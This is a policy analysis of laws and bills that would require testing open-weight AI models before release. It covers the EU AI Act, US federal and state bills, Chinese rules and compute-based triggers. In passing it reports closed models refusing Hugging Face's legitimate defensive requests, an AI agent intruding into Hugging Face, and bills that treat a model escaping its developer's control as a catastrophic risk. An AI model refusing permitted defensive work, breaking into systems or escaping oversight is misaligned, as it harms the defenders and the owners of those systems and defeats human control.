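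Cyber evaluations need less of this translation because the model can carry out much of the attack itself, as GLM-5.3 did in Anthropic's browser session.

### Costs to users, defenders and smaller developers

On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The signatories stress that open models offer privacy, independence from suppliers and more competition, and that defenders need tools comparable to those of attackers. A law that reduces the supply of open models would reduce all of these benefits.

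Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched an alliance of companies to build open security tools. Its founding statement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, describes a recent case in which an open model helped defenders. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, closed models blocked the company's requests for help because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, running on its own machines, to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

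The case also shows how delaying a release can do harm. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and the intrusion happened in July. If a two-month review had held up the release, Hugging Face would have had to use an older model.

The alliance opposes "blanket restrictions" but not testing as such, and itself calls for rigorous evaluation. Amodei agrees with the signatories about competition and customer control, but he disputes that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and that the question should be decided by testing. Nvidia, like Anthropic, has money at stake, since it sells the chips that people need to run their own models.

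The signatories also warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026 and American models for 36.5%, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. If a country restrains its own developers while its residents can still download foreign models, it may lose the industry and still face the danger. CEPS gives the example of Italy, which banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, although the weights remained available to download.

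MacCarthy would require every model to pass the tests before entering the American market, wherever its developer is based. He thinks this would also give the United States leverage in its talks with China. Amodei accepts that testing must be global to work, and he thinks China may cooperate against biological weapons because they endanger it too. Neither can show that China will agree. The objection is a strong reason to apply the rule to foreign models and to expect less from a national law than from an international one. It would defeat the case for a national law only if that law had almost no influence over foreign developers.

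Critics also say that mandatory tests would protect the large closed companies from competition. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who see a danger of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. A company with billions in revenue can absorb the cost of testing and delay more easily than a small laboratory can.

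This charge applies less to Amodei's proposal than it would to a rule for open models alone, because his proposal covers Anthropic's own models and he welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities. The same tests can still burden some developers more than others. A two-month review would last about as long as GLM-5.2 was Z.ai's newest model. A developer with a hosted service could earn money from that service during the review, as Z.ai did during its two-week delay, but a small laboratory that only publishes weights would not have that income. The objection is therefore a reason for short deadlines and public funding for the tests.

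### Whether the tests are good enough for a law

A law that can block a model's release needs evidence that would survive a challenge. Capability evaluations often don't provide it, so some people conclude that they should inform developers without binding them. Bengio and colleagues supply much of the evidence that evaluations are unreliable, though they don't draw that conclusion. Besides their warning about benchmark results, they report that testers still find it hard to judge how robust a model's safeguards are. The first Japanese test of GLM-5.3 rated it below its predecessor because of faulty settings, which shows how badly an official result could go wrong.

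A mandate could make a bad test more harmful, because users and insurers might treat an official pass as proof of safety. An unjustified fail would keep a useful model from everyone.

These errors matter most when a single result decides the outcome. A duty to test and report can rely on imperfect methods because other people can check and correct the results. Refusing a release requires much stronger safeguards, such as having another laboratory reproduce the results and giving the developer a chance to contest them. Without mandatory tests, the decision would be left to developers, who rely on the same immature methods and have a stake in the outcome.

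The idea of a legal duty to test also predates the current dispute. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the federal government set criteria for deciding which open models should be tested before release (NTIA).

### Publishing weights as protected speech

In the United States, a developer could challenge the law under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The argument would be:

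1. Publishing computer code is speech, and weights are a kind of code.
2. A law that forbids publication until an official approves it is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional.
3. A law requiring approval before the release of weights is therefore presumptively invalid.

The best precedent concerns encryption. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled against export rules that required a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption source code online. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no guarantee of prompt court review. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

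The precedents are weaker than they look. The panel's opinion in *Bernstein* is not binding, because the court withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. Both cases also concerned source code, which programmers write and read to exchange ideas, whereas nobody reads billions of weights that way. A developer could answer that researchers do study weights and that training involves choices about what a model will output, but this argument would extend the precedents to something new.

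Even if weights count as speech, the government can regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at the program's function. A rule aimed at function must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it must not burden speech more than necessary. A test of whether a model can break into computers fits that reasoning well. A biology test is harder to defend, because much of the danger lies in what the model would tell people, and blocking a release on that ground looks more like censorship.

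None of these cases concerned model weights, so the outcome is uncertain. A duty to test and report would be easier to defend than a licence, although a developer could still object to being forced to disclose results. If the law includes a power to refuse release, the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) might help it survive. The Supreme Court held in that case that a state which required approval for films had to decide quickly, go to court itself to stop a showing, and bear the burden of proof. An AI law with similar protections and a precise standard would answer the main complaints in *Bernstein*.

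### Two middle positions

In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company in Nvidia's alliance, proposed staged release in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Before publishing a model's weights, the company would let vetted defenders fine-tune the model on its machines and vetted researchers study its internal workings. At each step, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. The choice would depend on the model and on how well society can defend itself, so a model that is too dangerous to publish today might be safe to publish later. Özcan and colleagues also favour a tiered approach.

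Thinking Machines tested its open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, internally, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This is more testing than most developers do, and it shows that a company committed to open weights can test before release. But the comparison with existing open models has the weakness described above, since each new release raises the baseline for the next. The company accepts that it is not enough on its own for a model to stay within the existing frontier of dangerous capabilities.

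The proposal is voluntary, and Thinking Machines says it has not decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how to treat uncertainty, or how to measure society's readiness. A statute would have to specify all three. Staging also suits the company commercially, because it sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker.

The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats, including Chinese companies copying their models. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, proposes that any laboratory claiming this protection commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The government could enforce this condition without licensing every release, and users would get a steady supply of American alternatives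 to Chinese models.

The exchange would bind only companies that want the protection, not Z.ai, Moonshot or an American developer that preferred to publish on its own terms. It could therefore supplement a testing law but not replace one. The schedule could also put pressure on the evaluators, since a failed test would delay a release that customers were expecting and that the government had bargained for. The institute acknowledges that the range of suitable models is narrow. They have to be strong enough to compete with the best Chinese releases and safe enough to publish, and each stronger Chinese release makes it harder to meet both conditions.

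## What existing laws and bills require

As of early December 2026, no law in force in the European Union, the United States or China requires developers to pass an independent test for dangerous capabilities before publishing a model's weights. The EU's AI Act comes closest, requiring developers of the most powerful models, including open ones, to evaluate them and reduce the risks. However, the developers run the evaluations themselves and don't need anyone's approval to release a model. The US government reviews leading models under a voluntary programme that reportedly excludes open-weight models. China checks AI services before the public can use them, mostly for political and social content.

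Several bills in the US Congress would go further, but none has become law. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The first five rows of the table list measures that governments have adopted, and the rest list bills and drafts.

| Instrument | Status | Covers open weights? | Trigger | Who tests | Power to block release | Sanction |
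|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Yes | Presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Developer, with outside evaluators under the Code of Practice | No prior approval; Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
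| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 2027 | Yes | Close to California's | Developer | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| US Executive Order 14409 and August framework | In effect, voluntary | Reportedly not | Classified benchmark of cyber capability | US government | None | None |
| Chinese rules on generative AI services | In force since August 2023 | Only public services that use them | A public service that can influence opinion | Developer, which files the results | Regulator can hold up the service | Up to suspension of the service |
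| FRONTIER Act | House bill, July 2026 | Yes | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; extra duties by revenue and spending | Developer; a licensed outside body for the largest | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an order |
| American AI Security Act | House bill, November 2026 | Unclear | Commerce Department rules | National Security Agency | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline | Unclear |
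| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill, September 2025 | Yes, by name | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Energy Department | Only if the developer does not take part | At least $1 million per day |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | No published text by mid-September 2026 | Unclear | "Most advanced" capabilities | Under negotiation | Yes, with a challenge in federal court | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Company proposal, autumn 2026 | Unclear | Imminent risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Independent evaluators under the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request | Unclear |

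### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a class for the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. Epoch AI's estimate of DeepSeek V4-Pro's training compute is 3% below the threshold, a margin much smaller than the likely error in an outside estimate.

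The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and offering the weights for download is one way of doing that. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before releasing a systemic-risk model there.

The Act's open-source exemption mostly concerns paperwork. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption waives the first two duties for models with public weights and a free and open-source licence, unless the model counts as a systemic risk. Some open-weight models do not qualify because of their licences. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission took the view that a licence is not free and open-source if it restricts use above a certain scale or demands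 separate commercial permission. On that reading, the full GLM-5.3 would probably not qualify because of the security review in its licence, but GLM-5.3-Flash probably would.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to systemic-risk models whatever their licence. It requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article doesn't specify which capabilities to test for or which results would be too dangerous.

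A Code of Practice from July 2025 fills part of that gap. Developers can follow it or show compliance another way. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes the steps in the Code's safety chapter. The developer first writes a framework for managing risk, which it must confirm at least two weeks before launch. It then identifies the risks, works out how each could lead to harm and evaluates the model, for instance through benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much the model helps people. Next, it compares the results with risk tiers it has defined itself. It may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office before release.

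The tiers need safety margins, which address much the same problem that arises when a model is near a threshold. A margin has to allow for capabilities that emerge after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and people getting around the safeguards. A drafter could copy this requirement almost unchanged. But the developer sets both the tiers and the margins, so two companies with the same test results could lawfully reach opposite decisions.

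Other parts of the Code, such as continuous monitoring, suit closed models better, and the duty to secure the weights ends when the developer publishes them. Open releases also affect which closed models have this duty, as shown in a template for following the Code from METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. A closed model is exempt if it is less capable than an open-weight model already on the market. Each stronger open release therefore exempts more closed models, so the rule already applies a form of marginal-risk reasoning.

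Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a published model becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model like V4-Pro, that would be about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who does it doesn't take on the provider's duties, and only the original developer has to test for tampering.

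The guidelines treat later versions that a developer builds on the same pre-training run as one model, so GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would count as one. The Code still requires the developer to repeat the full assessment when its reasons for judging the risk acceptable no longer hold, which mostly keeps updates from escaping testing. An update that more than tripled a model's score for building attacks would be a strong case for a new assessment.

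Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers do not have to wait between reporting a model and releasing it, so a company could file the report one day and publish the weights the next. The Commission can act before publication if it already has grounds for concern, but it has no routine opportunity to do so. How much a recall can achieve after people have copied the weights is a question of enforcement.

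### American state laws and the vetoed SB 1047

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, so publishing the weights counts. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time of release. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments. The state doesn't test the model and can't stop the release.

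The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's, though with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Trahan, groups Illinois SB 315 with the California and New York laws on frontier safety. It refers to all three to explain how the federal bill would limit state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

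A revenue threshold is better suited to closed developers than to open ones. A company that gives its best model away can greatly affect what attackers can do while earning too little for California's extra duties to apply.

California almost adopted something much closer to mandatory testing in 2024. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. The developer's responsibility extended to derivative models, including those that strangers made from open weights, unless someone else had spent more than $10 million and at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on fine-tuning. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a rule for only the largest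 and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### The federal review and its exemption for open weights

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

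The order covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model under it. It also rules out using the programme as a basis for mandatory licensing or preclearance of a model's publication. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the programme as voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing. A binding test would need separate legal authority, most plausibly an act of Congress.

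An earlier draft went much further. The Next Web reports that it included a mandatory 90-day review before release, and that Trump rejected it on 21 May because he was concerned it could weaken America's lead in AI.

The order's text does not distinguish between open and closed models. The exemption for open-weight models came with the framework that implemented the order. At a closed meeting on 4 August, White House officials told leading AI companies that Chinese open-weight models would not be subject to the tests, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models are also exempt. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so the evidence for its exact scope is second-hand.

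National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said around the same time that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of going through the process. CAISI still published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September despite the exemption.

For closed developers, the programme may be less voluntary than it looks. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, host Jordan Schneider mentions the Trump administration taking Anthropic's Claude Fable offline and quotes policy analyst Dean Ball, who describes a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime". Such pressure can work on an American company that runs its model as a service, but it gives the government little leverage over a foreign company that has already published its weights.

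### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, is the most detailed of the federal proposals. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, and two House committees received it the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It uses California's definition of deployment and therefore covers published weights. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can send it to testers without triggering the duties that come with release.

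The bill also covers developers that first offer a model as a hosted service and publish its weights later. It lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk and requires a new transparency report. If the bill had applied to GLM-5.3, Z.ai would probably have had to report once when it opened the service and again when it released the weights two weeks later.

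How much a developer must do depends on its size:

- Any developer of a model that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a transparency report before or at the time of release.
- A "large" developer must also publish a risk framework, explain in it how it assesses dangerous capabilities and uses outside assessors, and pay for an annual audit. This tier starts at more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months.
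- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation.

The smallest developers have no clear duty to test. Their reports must cover the assessments they carried out under their risk framework, but only large developers must have one. The verification organisations mainly judge whether a company manages its risks adequately. These organisations must report at least every six months, but at the pace of Z.ai's releases, a developer could publish a model and replace it between two reports.

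Section 8, as summarised by Trahan's office, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development or release if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These protections resemble those the Supreme Court required in *Freedman*.

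The developer of an open-weight model may publish its transparency report at the same time as the weights, when a suspension would come too late to prevent copying. A verification organisation could provide earlier warning, because it must refer any imminent catastrophic risk it finds to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only the very largest companies must have such an organisation. To make the emergency power work for open models, a drafter would need to require the report some weeks before release.

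Another problem is the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A model can meet the definition by giving help with a weapon, if that help is "not publicly available". A developer could argue that help from an existing open-weight model is publicly available, so a new model that only matches it adds no risk under the definition.

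A later clause, however, excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form, but only if they can find it in a source "other than a foundation model", the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. An earlier model's answers therefore don't count as part of the baseline under that clause. The bill applies this limit to information but not to assistance in general. A clearer text would specify in both places whether the baseline includes existing models, because if it does, each release makes the next one easier to defend.

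On its face, the bill covers foreign developers, because it applies to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" and has no exemption for companies based abroad. But its compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would leave out many of the models at issue. Epoch AI estimates that V4-Pro, for example, used only about a tenth of that. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it.

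The July version of the bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. That may change. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only less strict state laws and expand incident reporting.

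### Two bills that would require government tests

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, is the clearest on open weights. Its definition of "deploy" includes "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition of these systems, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

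The bill would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over the model's code, training data and weights on request. Handing over weights is a smaller concession for an open-weight developer than for a closed one, since the public will soon have them anyway. Handing over training data is a larger concession than handing over weights, because most open-weight developers keep their data secret. The bill also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, which could include foreign developers and people who fine-tune published models.

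The bill prohibits deployment by anyone who has not taken part in testing or has withheld requested material. It doesn't require models to achieve any particular result, so a developer that cooperated fully could receive a report describing serious dangers and still lawfully publish the weights. The tests would have to match or exceed the methods people use in practice to get around a model's safeguards, but the bill doesn't mention fine-tuning by the testers. It also gives the Energy Department no deadline for finishing a test, and it is unclear whether a developer could publish the weights during a test.

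The American AI Security Act would attach consequences to the findings of its pre-release reviews. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November, according to MeriTalk. The Commerce Department would define which models are covered. Before first releasing a covered model, and again before deploying a substantially modified version, its developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about training, safety tests and release plans. The review would cover whether the model could launch a cyberattack or help build chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

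The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. After that, the developer could generally release the model only if it followed the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, and a later finding would come too late if the weights had already been published.

MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer thinks outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. It is unclear from public accounts of the bill whether it treats publishing weights as deployment and whether it applies to foreign companies. His separate China FIREWALL Act, a purchasing rule, would keep Chinese open-weight models off US government devices but would not affect what anyone else can download.

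### Drafts and a proposal for a kill switch

Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, a decision developers could challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. As of 14 September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who would run the tests, though Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies whose models would be advanced enough for the bill to cover, but it is unclear how the bill would treat Chinese open-weight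 developers.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relies on a Politico report, the government could halt a model only if there were an imminent risk of it killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act's figures are almost the same, but it lets the Commerce Secretary issue an order and defend it afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

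That extra step would protect developers against political misuse of the power. It would also take time, and the draft as reported has no rule that keeps the weights private while the judge decides. Truthout's report doesn't mention open weights, although Amodei has publicly argued for testing both open and closed models.

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is written with only closed models in mind. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow a dangerous model, and would require the companies to build the technical means to do so (Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)). No company can build such a switch for weights it has published, so the requirement, read literally, would either prohibit open weights or have no effect on them.

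### China's service rules, guidance and export controls

China has the most experience with checking AI before release, but its binding rules concern services. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and file it with the authorities. The measures exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. Z.ai must therefore comply for its own chatbot, but publishing weights alone doesn't clearly create a duty to file.

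Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that companies delayed releases for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out China's approval system. The first approvals were in effect licences, but the process has since become more like registration. Companies still run many tests and submit the results, but most of this work concerns political and social content. Passing the tests gives little indication of whether a model can build a cyberattack. Sheehan nevertheless thinks the system has prepared China well to deal with AI-enabled attacks if its leaders come to see them as a comparable threat.

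China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is guidance, so it neither requires testing nor sets penalties. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, prepared it under the direction of the country's internet regulator and released it on 14 September 2026 (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that self-improving models might develop beyond human control. The document classifies risks, sets out principles for grading them and gives safety advice to developers, operators and users. Regulators could later turn parts of it into binding standards. They are already drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

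Export controls could affect published weights sooner. On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, including AI models, to its list of prohibited or restricted exports. It also required companies to register any export of these technologies from that day until the revised list takes effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that 26 of the additions would need an export licence and 14 would be banned from export.

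It is unclear whether posting weights on a public site counts as an export. Licensing Chinese technology abroad is one of the triggers for registration, and releasing a model under an open-weight licence arguably does this whenever someone abroad accepts the licence. If the ministry adopts this reading, Chinese developers will have to register with the state before they publish a covered model, and they may need its permission for some models. The rules would aim to control who gets the technology and might not require any test of what the model can do.

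## Which models must be tested, and what result counts as too dangerous

A testing law needs a scope trigger, which determines the models a developer must submit, and a capability threshold, which determines the results that can hold up a release. Existing laws and bills mostly use training compute as the trigger, and few define a threshold that a tester could apply. A poorly chosen trigger can let a dangerous model be released untested or make a university spend months testing a harmless one. Even when the right models are tested, a bad threshold can lead to the wrong decision about release.

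### Training compute

Training compute has two advantages as a trigger for testing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a high threshold would affect only the few companies that can afford the largest training runs. A developer can also calculate the figure before training starts and plan for the tests.

For most language models, a good approximation is:

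training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters, or weights, and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four to work out how the weights should change. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only those are included in N.

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has 49 billion active parameters. Training a model of that size reaches the EU's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP at 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 49 × 10⁹), or about 34 trillion, tokens, and the American figure of 10²⁶ at about 340 trillion. An official would need the company's training records to find out how many tokens Mistral used, but *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies don't necessarily disclose their exact compute or even keep track of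 it.

The formula also shows how badly compute can rank models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from 2024. All 405 billion of its parameters are active, which implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. A model with 49 billion active parameters would need only 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same amount of text, less than half the EU threshold. Llama used almost four times the EU threshold, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, a much stronger model from 2026, falls just below it on Epoch AI's estimate. The American threshold is higher, and even GPT-5 would fall below it on Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

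A fixed compute threshold also exempts stronger models each year as training becomes more efficient. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, well below the threshold.

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a compute threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of machines and models trained below the threshold are not dangerous. Developers can get around the monitoring by spreading training over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that doing this over 100-megabit connections costs about three times as much as ordinary training, which a determined developer could afford. Hidden training is less of a problem for a law about release than for one about training, because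 publishing the weights reveals that the model exists, so the harder problem for a release law is dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build one, drawn from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, enlarge an existing model, or let the model use more computing power when it answers (inference compute). None of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* compares takes inference compute into account. It matters a good deal for open weights, because the person who downloads them decides how long the model works on a problem and how often it tries again. *Beyond Training* concludes that compute is still useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, but can't govern what happens after training.

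### Screening, closeness to the frontier and developer size

A screening test is a short automated evaluation used to decide whether a model needs a full one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends running a quick, inexpensive benchmark first, followed by intensive work by experts if the score suggests that the model could be dangerous. The voluntary American review also uses benchmarks to select models. It covers only closed American models whose results show the "most advanced" cyber capabilities, according to 第一财经's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026).

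Screening measures dangerous ability much more directly than compute does, and it need not cost much. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers over recent years and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them. Japan's browser-attack test cost $679 in model charges for GLM-5.3, so running it on all 857 models would cost about $582,000 at that rate. Skilled staff are scarcer than money, and they are needed to notice when a low score comes from a faulty set-up, as it did in the first Japanese run. The number of models also becomes a problem once testing extends beyond the leading developers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the evaluation of thousands of open models as an unsolved problem because their designs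 differ and new ones keep appearing.

The cut-off for the screen should be low, because a missed model gets no further test. Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a screen flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The authority runs about 14 full evaluations instead of 100, but on average it misses one in ten dangerous models. If a lower cut-off raised those rates to 98% and 30%, the authority would run about 33 evaluations and miss one in fifty. The extra 19 evaluations are probably worth the money, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

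The authority could also look at how close a model comes to the best closed ones. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive evaluation, with an outside audit, for open releases that exceed the closed frontier. They would use standard protocols for models at the frontier and simplified ones for models well below it. DeepSeek adopted a related scheme in early December 2026, with a separate rating for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes its three levels:

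- L1 is for models below the strongest open-weight model in the field. DeepSeek may publish their weights.
- L2 is for models that match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but remain below a reference set of frontier models. Publication requires extra conditions, which according to Inc. Russia include a further risk assessment and approval by an internal ethics committee.
- L3 is for models at or above the frontier set. DeepSeek may not publish their weights unless it has documented a margin of safety below its red line, the level of risk it considers unacceptable.

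GLM-5.3 shows how much such a rating depends on the choice of test. By Z.ai's figures, it scored slightly above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws, which would make it L3 if those two were the reference set. On ExploitGym, which measures the ability to build attacks, it solved about half as many tasks as either of them, which would make it L2. A rule based on such ratings would have to name its tests and specify that a model's highest rating counts.

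The larger weakness is that the frontier moves. Suppose danger begins at 60 on a 100-point scale, the best closed model scores 65, and the law covers open models within 10 points of it. An open model that scores 60 must be tested. A year later the best closed model scores 90, and an open model that scores 75 is exempt, though it is more dangerous than the earlier one. Regulators can use closeness to the frontier to decide how much effort to put into testing a model, but trailing the frontier is a poor reason to exempt it.

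Developer size is the easiest trigger to verify, since companies already report their revenue. But it has little to do with what a downloaded model can do, and a rule based on it would miss a small laboratory that fine-tuned another developer's strong model. Size is more useful for deciding who pays for the test and how much help the developer gets.

| Trigger | When the answer is known | Main advantage | What it misses |
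|---|---|---|---|
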